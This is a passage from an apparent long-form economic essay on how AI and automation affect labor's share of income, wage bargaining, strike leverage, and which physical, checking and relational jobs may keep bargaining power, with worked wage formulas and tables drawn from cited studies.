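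In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2021) reviewed estimates of how much each cause contributed and concluded that together they explain the decline "many times over". They attribute much of this overcounting to studies that compare industries, firms or regions. Automation, imports and the decline of unions often affected the same workers, so separate studies can attribute the same decline to each of the three. Such comparisons also miss effects on the whole economy, such as displaced workers pushing down wages in every other industry. Technology probably accounts for a large part of the long decline, but nobody has a reliable percentage.

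### The decline since the pandemic

In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (November 2026), a Boston Fed brief, Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei examine the most recent fall in the labor share. They follow labor shares from 2019 to 2025 in industries about as narrow as hospitals or food manufacturing, and assess whether technological change or rising market power can explain the differences between industries. The decline was widespread across industries and appears under each common definition of the labor share they use.

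Garga and Olivei conclude that technology played some role. They find less evidence that firms gained market power independently of technology, but caution that technology may have given some firms more of it. Software, for example, is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so a company that can afford the best system may pull ahead of its rivals and then raise its prices. Technology would then both lower θ and raise μ in the formula.

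*Welfare gains from technology substantially reduced by tech-driven rise in market power* (Horwich, 2026) describes research that found technology had raised productivity since 1980, but that the gains went increasingly to a few firms. Markups rose sharply at the leading firms, while the cost of the technology kept new competitors out. Whether the productivity gains or the higher markups have the larger effect matters for wages, because higher markups reduce labor's share without adding output to offset the loss.

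### AI's effect on pay and jobs so far

Most of the long decline happened before today's AI existed. Even in the Commerce Department's recent figures, employees lost 1.3 of the 2.1 points that they lost between 2021 and 2025 by 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. Roytburg quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who attributes the productivity gains behind the record low to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. Scheid attributes part of the recent fall to AI adoption. The timing is consistent with this in 2026, when the share fell quickly as companies adopted much better models, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the fall.

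The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and they showed up in jobs more than in pay.

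The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole company, such as a fall in sales, but it is less able to rule out causes specific to certain occupations. For example, technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would have hurt junior programmers even without AI.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, and users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. This is compatible with the American result, because an employer can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of existing staff, and the average over all workers would barely change.

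By November 2026, there was no sign of mass displacement, and layoffs had hardly changed in September. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, saw "relatively little displacement" and some evidence that AI was adding jobs. But he also saw signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. In the third quarter, US business output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked grew by only 0.1%. Widespread automation would produce figures like these, but so would companies getting more work from staff they had already hired.

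AI could also lower labor's share without replacing many workers, if a few companies earned most of the profits from it. Barr contrasted this with a future in which competition makes AI cheap and spreads the gains widely.

### What the labor share implies about a strike

The labor share gives some information about workers' collective leverage. Suppose each worker earns what the last worker hired adds to output, and each further departure reduces output by at least as much as the one before. Then if all workers left, output would fall by at least the total they earn. In an economy with a labor share of 53%, that is a loss of at least 53% of output.

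How far above this minimum it lies depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is constant and above 1, the fraction of output that remains after everyone stops work is (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where s is the labor share. The table compares two labor shares, one close to the US nonfarm business average in the 1980s and the other close to the figure for late 2026.

| Elasticity between labor and capital | Withdrawal loss, labor share 62% | Withdrawal loss, labor share 53% |
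|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 4 | 72% | 63% |
| Perfect substitutes | 62% | 53% |

The nine-point fall in labor's share affects workers' leverage less than the elasticity does. If AI raised the elasticity from 1 to 4 and labor's share stayed at 53%, workers as a group would lose more than a third of their leverage with no change in the official statistics. The formula assumes the economy has time to reorganize around the machines it already has. In a strike of a few days it would not have that time, and the loss of output would be closer to 100%.

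The minimum changes if pay differs from what the last worker adds to output. If employers hold wages below that amount, a strike would reduce output by more than the labor share implies. It could reduce output by less where workers receive large rents, because part of their pay comes from bargaining rather than from what they add. If the labor share falls because those rents shrink, as Stansbury and Summers describe, the economy can therefore remain as dependent on workers as before.

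## How the option to automate weakens workers in wage bargaining

The option to automate can lower wages even if no one installs a machine. In a simple model of wage bargaining, an employer who can't reach an agreement with the worker gets nothing. Once a machine can do the job, the employer can use it instead, so the worker can offer only what the employer saves by not using the machine.

Let c be the cost of having a machine do the work. If talks fail, the employer still gets the output p and pays c for it, which leaves p − c. The surplus from dealing with the worker is then (p − b) − (p − c), or simply c − b, and the wage becomes

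w = b + β(c − b)

In the earlier example, the worker produced 100, could get 40 elsewhere, took half the surplus and earned 70. If the employer could instead use a machine that costs 60, the wage falls to 50. The employer still prefers the worker, who is cheaper than the machine, so a count of machines in use would show no automation. If the machine's cost falls below 40, no wage is acceptable to both sides and the machine replaces the worker.

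Once a machine can do the job, the wage no longer depends on the worker's output. Suppose better materials raise the output of the job to 140, whether a person or a machine does it. The wage would have risen from 70 to 90 without the machine, but with the machine available it stays at 50 and the employer keeps the whole gain.

A worker who outperforms the machine has some protection. If the machine costs 60 but produces only 80, compared with the worker's 100, the employer's fallback is worth 20 instead of 40, and the wage is 60. So c should include both the machine's cost and the value of the output lost by using it instead of the worker.

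The formula also assumes that the employer can run the machine during the dispute. Sometimes the employer can use it only by ending talks for good, for example by closing a department and building a robot line. In 1986 Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that an alternative of this kind affects the bargain only if it gives a party more than they would have got without it. In that case the wage stays at 70 as long as the machine costs at least 70, and equals the machine's cost if it costs less.

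| Machine's cost | Wage if the machine can run during the dispute | Wage if the employer must switch for good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 45 | 42.50 | 45 |
| Below 40 | job goes | job goes |

AI software is probably closer to the middle column than industrial robots were, because a company can often subscribe for a month and cancel. If so, AI starts to hold down pay while it is still fairly expensive.

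The worker's outside option can fall too, since other employers can buy the same machine. If b drops from 40 to 20 while the machine costs 60, the wage falls from 50 to 40. Lower wages make automation less profitable, which should slow it down. But in the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), they don't stop firms from automating too much. Workers are also customers, and at any wage, a firm that automates keeps the whole cost saving while its competitors bear most of the lost sales. When wages get close to the cost of AI, spending falls because people who still have jobs are paid less, rather than because of layoffs.

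### What the threat does to a whole labor market

*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) adds the threat of automation to a standard model of job search to explain why American wages change so little when demand for workers changes sharply. The number of vacancies per unemployed person, a measure of how hard it is to hire, fluctuates about 40 times as much as real wages. In the usual models, firms competing for scarce workers bid wages up much faster than actually happens.

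In an earlier version, Leduc and Liu's *Robots or Workers?* (2020), a firm starts each period with an unfilled position and learns what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is low enough, the firm buys a robot, which does the job as well as a person, and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it looks for a worker and, if it finds one, they bargain over the wage. If they fail to agree, the firm still has a vacancy that it may be able to automate later. Cheaper robots make that vacancy worth more, so the firm will pay less to fill it.

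Automation is most attractive in a boom, when firms can sell whatever they produce. So the employer's fallback improves just when workers would normally push for higher wages. The option to automate also creates jobs in the model, because firms open more positions when they can fill them with either workers or machines. Low unemployment can therefore coincide with weak wage growth, as it did in the United States in the late 2010s.

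Leduc and Liu fitted the model to quarterly American data from 1985 to 2018 and then removed automation from the model. In the 2020 version of the paper, this reduced the swings in vacancies per unemployed person from about 40 times the swings in wages to about 9 times. In the 2023 version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, the ratio fell by only 36%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how the model is set up.

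The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), also by Leduc and Liu, uses the model to explain the fall in the labor share. They estimate that the share would have been about 59.5% at the end of 2018, instead of 56%, if automation had stayed at its long-run average. The 3.5-point difference is half of the seven points lost since 2000. But it combines the effect of the robots that firms installed with the effect of the threat to install them, so the threat alone accounts for an unknown part of it.

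A model with no automation but a lower β, which weakens workers generally, explained less than the automation model. After some shocks, it also predicted that wages would rise where the automation model has them fall.

Leduc and Liu also compared 15 American industries between 2001 and 2019. When computers became cheaper, vacancies rose more and unemployment fell more in the industries where machines could take over the most work. This supports the model's predictions about jobs but doesn't test its predictions about pay.

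### Evidence from American and German wages

Testing the effect on pay requires separating the threat of automation from automation itself. In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) matched workers in the Current Population Survey, a large US government household survey, with an index of how easily machines could take over each occupation. Workers in the more threatened occupations earned less, even where employers had not adopted the technology. Their pay also rose less with experience, as it would under a wage ceiling, which experienced workers reach before beginners do.

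The index measures what machines could do in principle, and occupations that score high on it may have been declining for other reasons, such as competition from abroad. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) handles this problem better by studying German manufacturing from 1998 to 2018. It measures each district's exposure to robots in the car industry and isolates the part that follows robot adoption in six other European countries. Local conditions in Germany should not affect that part much.

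The study examines how exposure to robots affects the markdown, which is the revenue the last worker brings in divided by the wage (ν in the labor share formula). On average, German manufacturers paid 79 cents in wages for each euro of revenue the last worker brought in. Exposure to robots barely changed the markdown across all workers and districts.

An effect appears only among routine workers in East German districts with relatively low union coverage. There, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the markdown by 0.05. A typical routine worker would then get about 75 cents of the extra euro instead of 77. In districts with stronger unions, the effect was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Byambasuren attributes the effect to East German workers having fewer employers to choose from and being reluctant to move away. Most of the big car plants are in the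 west, so workers in the east also more often faced the possibility of robots than robots already in use.

This result is suggestive but fragile. It comes from one of twelve combinations of region, union coverage and type of work, and testing that many makes a chance finding more likely. When Byambasuren also accounts for robots in other industries, the estimate stays about the same but is no longer significant by the stricter of two tests.

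The two studies seem to disagree about unions. Arnoud finds that the threat of automation lowers wages more where unions are stronger, and Byambasuren finds the opposite. A study summarized in National Affairs' *Real work* supports Arnoud's finding. It found that robots weakened the link between low unemployment and rising prices more in American cities with many union members.

The formula can explain the American results. A machine lowers the wage by β(p − c), so workers with more bargaining power lose more. When β is 0.5, a machine that costs 60 lowers the wage from 70 to 50. When β is 0.25, it lowers the wage from 55 to 45, so the workers with more bargaining power are still better paid after their larger loss.

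The threat of automation may not weaken German unions in this way, because they mostly negotiate for a whole industry in a region. A single employer can't reopen the agreed pay scale by threatening to bring in robots, as an American employer bargaining with its own staff might. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, which covers 15 rich countries and the 50 American states since the 1980s, indicates that collective bargaining supports wages in automatable occupations but may also reduce those occupations' share of employment.

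### Why well-paid jobs attract automation

In the wage formula, a worker whom a cheap machine could replace takes a pay cut and keeps the job. But if a union contract, a licensing rule or a company's pay scale prevents the cut, the employer compares the machine's cost with the wage it has to pay. The worker can then lose the job even though the machine costs more than the wage the worker would have accepted.

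Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study this case. Suppose two workers have the same skills. One earns $27 an hour at a unionized plant, and the other earns $20 at a warehouse, which is the most either could earn outside the plant. A machine can do either job for $24 an hour. The plant installs it and saves $3 an hour, while the warehouse has no reason to. The displaced plant worker moves to warehouse work and loses $7 an hour.

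The economy as a whole is $4 an hour worse off, because it now spends $24 on a machine to free a worker who adds only $20 elsewhere. The plant's owners still gain, because most of what they save is the worker's rent, which was income to the worker and not a cost to society. Automating unpleasant or dangerous work is different, because high pay for such work compensates for a burden, and removing that burden is a real gain.

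To find out how much of this happened, Acemoglu and Restrepo scored 500 demographic groups of American workers by the share of their work that machines had displaced, much as they did in their 2022 study.

Wage changes within each group are evidence of lost rents. The lowest-paid members of a group presumably earned no rents, so they could lose only through weaker demand for workers like them. Between 1980 and 2016, each additional 10 percentage points of a group's tasks that went to machines lowered wages by about 16% in the lower part of the group's pay range and by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, the loss was about as large as at the bottom, as one would expect if machines still can't do some of the best-paid jobs.

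With a full set of controls, losing 10 percentage points of its tasks lowered a group's average pay by about 19%. Lost rents accounted for 3.7 points of that drop, which gives the study's estimate of one-fifth. Adjusting for job quality reduces the 3.7 points to 2.8, so extra pay for bad conditions explains only a small part of the drop attributed to lost rents.

As a second test, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked directly for high-rent jobs. These jobs pay more than other jobs pay similar workers, and workers rarely quit them and lose a lot when they are laid off. The groups most exposed to automation had moved out of these jobs fastest. The automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

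Acemoglu and Restrepo then used these estimates in a model of the whole economy, in which automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980. Weaker demand for the displaced workers accounts for 42 of those percentage points, and lost rents for the other 10. Automation cut costs enough to raise productivity by 3% over 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs canceled 60% to 90% of that gain.

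The evidence on wages is stronger than the estimate for productivity. The pattern within groups holds under several sets of controls, although the decline of unions is as hard to separate from automation here as in the 2022 study. The productivity estimate depends on the study's assumptions that each automated task saved 30% in costs and that rents stay fixed when machines arrive. If workers had accepted pay cuts to keep their jobs, more of the loss would have shown up as lower wages and less as lost productivity.

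In *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* (Dizikes, 2026), Acemoglu says, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

### Whether the problem is technology or power

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that employers who already have too much power can use any new tool against workers. They blame governments for letting unions decline, leaving the minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerating high unemployment. Both are economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement.

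Their best evidence comes from the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth sped up. Pay rose for most workers because unemployment was low enough for them to find other jobs. They conclude that the best AI policy is to make it easier for workers to organize, improve social insurance and keep unemployment down.

Bivens and Zipperer also contend that economists who blame technology for inequality always assume competitive labor markets, where nobody has power. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* is a partial exception because it allows for workers who earn more than the market requires. Most of automation's effect on inequality still comes through weaker demand for their work. But employers in its main model can't set wages below the value of what workers produce, which is the kind of power Bivens and Zipperer have in mind.

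Stronger unions raise β, but this increases wages less when the machine is cheaper. With a machine that costs 60, raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the wage from 50 to 58. With one that costs 45, the same change lifts it from 42.50 to 44.50. No union can push the wage above the machine's cost without putting the job at risk.

Low unemployment and better social insurance raise b instead. If the machine costs 60, raising b from 40 to 50 lifts the wage from 50 to 55. If the machine costs 45, the same increase in b eliminates the job, although the worker has 50 to fall back on. So the case for power over technology was strong while machines were expensive, but it weakens as they get cheaper.

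Higher pay may also bring cheaper machines sooner. In *Induced Automation* (2022), Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues linked patents for automation machinery to wages in the countries where the inventing firms sold their products. When the wages of low-skilled workers rose by 10%, these firms produced roughly 20% to 50% more automation inventions, while their other machinery inventions did not increase. A patent takes years to become a working machine in a factory, so workers can still benefit from a raise won today, but the gain may not last once the new machines arrive.

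Bivens and Zipperer acknowledged that AI might be the exception. In a May 2026 discussion, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) still described its level of alarm as "pretty low". Asked what to do if AI did devalue labor on a large scale, it turned from bargaining to ownership, which it said "has to be redistributed."

### Striking when the software keeps running

During a strike, the employer loses output and the strikers lose wages, which strike pay only partly replaces. *Unions and robots* points out that automation reduces the employer's loss without changing the strikers'.

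A strike can save the employer money. Suppose a company takes in 100 a week and pays 50 of it to its staff. If its software can maintain 80% of its sales without them, a strike costs the company 20 in sales and saves it 50 in wages. To hurt the company, the strikers have to stop more than half of its sales.

A strike may still hurt the company eventually, because software that runs well on the first day may do worse as faults pile up and unusual cases wait for someone to decide them. Suppose the company loses 10 in the first week, 15 in the second, and 5 more each week after that. It is worse off than normal from the tenth week on, but the strike as a whole has no net cost to it until after week 17. The union therefore needs a large strike fund, or members who can live without pay for four months.

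A short strike can still work if people control a step that everything else depends on. In October 2024, dockworkers closed ports along the American East and Gulf coasts and went back after three days with an offer of about 62% more pay over six years. The contract that followed in 2025 kept a ban on fully automated equipment and tied new partly automated machines to guaranteed jobs.

Hollywood's writers, by contrast, struck for 148 days in 2023, and its actors for 118. Studios had finished films and shows to release, so the strikes took much longer to hurt them. Under the writers' agreement, studios can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work, so a writer who reworks an AI draft isn't paid the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios also can't make writers use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated. The actors won the right to consent and be paid when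 a studio makes a digital copy of them.

In the wage formula, these clauses raise c. A studio with software that produces a draft for almost nothing still saves little if it must pay a writer in full. An actor's likeness offers firmer protection because the studio needs permission to use it, however good the software gets.

Other unions are trying to set limits before employers automate. Hyundai's South Korean union warned the company in January 2026 not to bring humanoid robots into its plants without the union's agreement. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *How Organized Workers Are Shaping AI Usage*, the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, wants newsrooms to stop publishing AI-written work that no person has overseen. National Nurses United opposes unproven or unsafe AI in clinical care.

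Unions have the most leverage before an AI system is installed, while the employer still depends on their members and often needs their knowledge to set it up. Some workers also withhold cooperation on their own. In a 2025 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, about three in ten employees admitted to undermining their employer's AI plans. The survey counted refusing to use the tools as undermining, so the figure is better evidence of reluctance than of organized resistance.

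The protections a union wins in a contract last only as long as the contract and bind only the employers who signed it. When the contract runs out, the union has to bargain again, and by then the machines may be better and cheaper. In the meantime, a studio or port that never signed can automate and take business from those that did.

### Seats on the board

Workers on a company's board can take part in decisions about automation before those decisions lead to disputes. In Germany, which has the best-known system, larger companies reserve a third or half of supervisory board seats for workers' representatives, and elected works councils negotiate over day-to-day management.

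Putting workers on company boards seems to have little effect on pay. A 1994 German reform stopped requiring certain newly founded corporations to have workers on their boards, while older ones still had to. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Companies with workers on the board did not pay noticeably higher wages or give workers a larger share of the profits. They outsourced less and invested more in buildings and machines than the others.

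So these representatives did not use their seats to keep machines out, and they may have made investment easier by giving both sides more reason to trust each other. But they held only a third of the seats and could not outvote the shareholders. A veto over automation would change the wage bargain much more, and the study can't show what workers would do with one.

### Steering technology toward assisting workers

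Another approach is to change which machines companies build. Brynjolfsson wants businesses and governments to favor AI that augments people, and he argues that American tax law favors automation instead by taxing wages more heavily than capital. The findings on lost rents give a further reason to choose augmentation. A company counts a worker's lost rent as a saving, so it will sometimes automate even when society as a whole loses. A tool that helps workers do their current tasks better, or improves a machine already in use, does not directly push anyone out of a high-rent job.

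A tax on AI use would raise c directly. The Economic Policy Institute's May discussion raised the idea of a "token tax" on the units of text that AI models process. If such a tax lifted the cost of a machine from 45 to 55, the wage in the example would rise from 42.50 to 47.50. But it would also make AI more expensive for a nurse who uses it to check a prescription, because the tax would apply whether AI assists a worker or replaces one.

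In *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that the distinction between automating work and augmenting workers is unreliable, because automating one person's task can open up work to someone else. London's taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which let many people who had never learned the streets drive passengers for a living. Similarly, software that diagnoses illness might take over part of a doctor's job and let nurses treat patients they now have to refer. A policy against such automation would protect the experts but keep other people from doing the work.

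This is a good objection to judging a technology by whose task it replaces, and it may well be right about incomes, but it does less to answer the worry about bargaining power. The cheap alternative that holds down an experienced taxi driver's wage is now a newcomer with a phone. The newcomers earn more than before, but each is easy to replace, so they have little rent to defend.

Taxi drivers still have leverage as a group because nobody else can do their work, so passengers can't get a ride if all the drivers stop. When a city allows driverless taxis, it starts to remove that leverage too, and this time automation doesn't open the job to other people.

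## When AI does most cognitive work but not physical work

Builders, nurses and electricians, like taxi drivers, may keep their collective leverage for years, because AI is taking over cognitive work much faster than physical work. Cheap cognitive work could even make these workers better paid and harder to do without. The size of this effect depends mainly on how well extra cognitive work can substitute for physical work.

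### Ten times the cognitive work

Suppose an economy makes everything from cognitive work, C, and physical work, P, which count equally in production. It starts with one unit of each. People do both kinds, total output is 1, and each group earns half of it. AI then takes over the cognitive work and does ten times as much. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output is

Y = 2CP / (C + P)

If the elasticity is 2, output is

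Y = ((√C + √P) / 2)²

In the table, P = 2 is the case where all displaced office workers move into physical work. The withdrawal loss is the output lost if all physical workers stop working.

| Elasticity | C | P | Output | Physical workers' share | Pay per unit of P | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 | 100% |
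| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 83% | 1.39 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 4.33 | 24% | 1.04 | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 5.24 | 31% | 0.81 | 52% |

An elasticity of 0.5 suits something like housing, where ten times as many architects' drawings don't produce many more houses without more builders. With physical work fixed at one unit, a tenfold increase in cognitive work raises output by 82%, and no amount of AI could more than double it. Builders' pay more than triples because their work stays scarce while drawings become cheap.

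If the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is 2, people can switch to things that need little physical work, such as films and software, and output more than quadruples. Physical workers' pay still doubles, but they lose bargaining power because the share of output lost if they all stopped working falls from 75% to 42%.

Office workers lose their jobs at either elasticity, and those who don't find physical work earn nothing. If they can all retrain and the elasticity is 0.5, pay for physical work falls from 1.65 to 1.39, still far above the 0.50 that everyone earned at the start. Assuming they can all retrain is optimistic, since a 55-year-old accountant can't easily become a roofer.

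The AI's owners have leverage too. With an elasticity of 0.5, output also drops to zero if they switch it off, unless former office workers still have the skills to do its work.

### Bottlenecks in software and science

Programmers were among the first to get large amounts of cheap cognitive work from AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

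Developers who used every generation of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code and saved changes 180% more often. But they worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software, because people still had to review the changes and decide what was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the two-input economy above, that elasticity would limit the rise in output to 26%, even with unlimited cognitive work.

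Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. They can't tell whether the new apps are poor or customers need time to discover them.

These bottlenecks may not last. Agents that work alone increased the number of saved batches of changes by 34% and the number of changes submitted for review by 72%, so AI seems to be moving into later stages of the work. The agents could not release software, so the 30% figure leaves out any effect they might have on releases. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers expect better AI to clear some of the remaining bottlenecks.

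It is also unclear how much human review AI's code will need. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated code reduced developers' understanding of their software. But it also cites a controlled experiment that found no sign that code written with AI's help was harder for later developers to maintain.

In science, the bottleneck is more often physical. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

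Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. How hard the output is to check depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise.

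A bottleneck gives leverage to whoever controls it, and that may not be a worker. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes how, once ideas are abundant, the hard choice is which of them should get laboratory time. Skilled technicians can ask for better terms if laboratories are short of them, but if equipment is the shortage, its owners gain instead. Hall quotes the Stanford data scientist James Zou, who says that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Both technicians and equipment are therefore scarce for now.

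### How long physical work may hold out

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies Moravec's observation that movement and perception are difficult for machines to a growth model by Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can eventually do all work. Bara assumes that physical tasks need far more computing power than cognitive ones and that machines can never do some of the physical tasks. If these include bottleneck work, which must expand or become ever more expensive for the economy to keep growing, labor permanently keeps a positive share of income. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, that share equals the weight of physical work in production, which is 50% in Bara's example.

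The 50% figure is probably too high, because Bara counts all physical work as human if machines can't do one essential part of it. If machines did 90% of physical work and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 1 throughout, the people doing the rest would get about 5% of income, though they could still halt the whole economy by stopping work.

In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, but these dates are not reliable. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but then uses the same number as operations per year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so correcting this shortens the time until AI takes over physical work to about six years. The example also has only about half a million workers. Raising that to 3 billion as well lengthens the time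 to about 49 years, or to 14 if computing power doubles every year instead of growing by 22%.

Computing power may not be the main obstacle, since better training data can greatly improve robots' performance. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), they finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior. But a hotel would still struggle to replace striking cleaners with robots that fail to finish the job almost half the time.

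Robots are further along in factories, which are more predictable than homes. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) describes humanoid robots in car plants. Garment factories are harder because a robot distorts soft fabric if it grips too firmly and can't pick it up if it grips too lightly. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the company Aitu are now in Chinese garment factories.

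Few humanoid robots do factory or warehouse work yet. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Only 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for logistics, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. That is about 4,000 robots, compared with hundreds of millions of factory workers worldwide. More than 60% were for entertainment, education, research and data collection. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, and 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the growth to robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. These counts leave out driverless cars and ordinary industrial robots, which also replace physical work.

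Robots could weaken physical workers' bargaining power long before replacing them all. In the economy with an elasticity of 0.5, ten units of AI cognitive work and one unit of human physical work, pay falls from 1.65 to 1.39 if robots add a second unit of physical work, the same fall as when office workers joined. But robots keep working during a strike, so the withdrawal loss drops from 100% to 45%. If robots do nine units, pay returns to 0.50 and the withdrawal loss is about 5%.

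The rise in physical workers' pay from 0.50 to 1.65 also gives employers a reason to buy robots that used to be too expensive.

### Checking AI's work and answering for it

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the scarce input to be people's ability to check AI's work and take responsibility for it. As computing gets cheaper, AI can do more tasks at very little cost, but checking the results takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way.

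A company can choose not to have a person check AI's work. Suppose an engineer charges $200 to check an AI-written engineering report, and one report in 100 contains an error that does $50,000 of damage. The expected damage is $500 per report, so a company that has to pay for all of it will hire the engineer. A company that expects to pay only $10,000 per error has an expected cost of $100 per report and will skip the check. If AI makes only one such error in 500 reports, the expected damage falls to $100 per report, and even a company that has to pay for all of it will skip the check.

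The engineer's leverage therefore depends on liability law and on how often AI is wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use AI's work unchecked, because the companies keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. They also warn that AI checking AI can create false confidence, since both may miss the same errors. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but a company may not do so if its competitors have stopped paying for human checks.

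The number of people able to check AI's work may also shrink. Experts usually learn by doing routine work as beginners. If AI does that work, fewer beginners will become experts. Hiring of young workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, which suggests that this may already be happening. Existing experts also help train their replacements when they record their knowledge for AI to learn from. Catalini and colleagues predict that a shrinking group of people will approve the work of a growing number of machines. These people could charge a lot while they were scarce, but few workers would be in that position.

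Taking responsibility may not give workers much leverage. Whoever signs a report has to be able to pay if it is wrong, and an insurer or a large company can pay far more than an engineer. Much of the income from carrying this risk may therefore go to owners of capital.

### Services that people want from a person

Customers may refuse a machine even when it does the job well. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where human involvement is part of the product's value, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and live performance. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas.

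Imas expects this sector to grow as AI makes other things cheap. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. As food became cheaper, people spent more of their money on other things, because they could eat only so much. Imas cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. Richer households already spend a larger share of their money on dining out, entertainment and education. The more relational sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans.

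Imas also has experimental evidence that AI reduces the value of exclusivity. Participants bid on art prints that were either one of a kind or one of many copies. Exclusivity added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made with AI. This supports the argument for art and luxuries, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a patient would choose a human nurse over a much better machine.

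Philip Trammell, an economist who has also written about labor as a luxury, replied that new technology creates new things to buy as well as making existing goods cheaper. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and the rich have always spent more on human performers than the poor, yet the share of income that goes to performers is still close to zero. Most of the extra money went to things that hadn't been invented in the Dark Ages. This is a strong objection to predicting future spending from what billionaires buy today. Imas accepts that labor's share may fall, but expects it to remain substantial.

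Even a large relational sector might have little leverage. A customer who wants a human barista can choose from millions, though Imas told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "humans are naturally scarce". If all baristas went on strike, people would lose something they enjoy and measured output would fall by what they normally spend on it, but the AI systems, power stations and factories would keep running.

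Childcare workers and teachers have leverage today partly because parents can't go to work when nurseries and schools close. If employers no longer need those parents' labor, a nursery strike won't disrupt their business.

### Work that the law reserves for people

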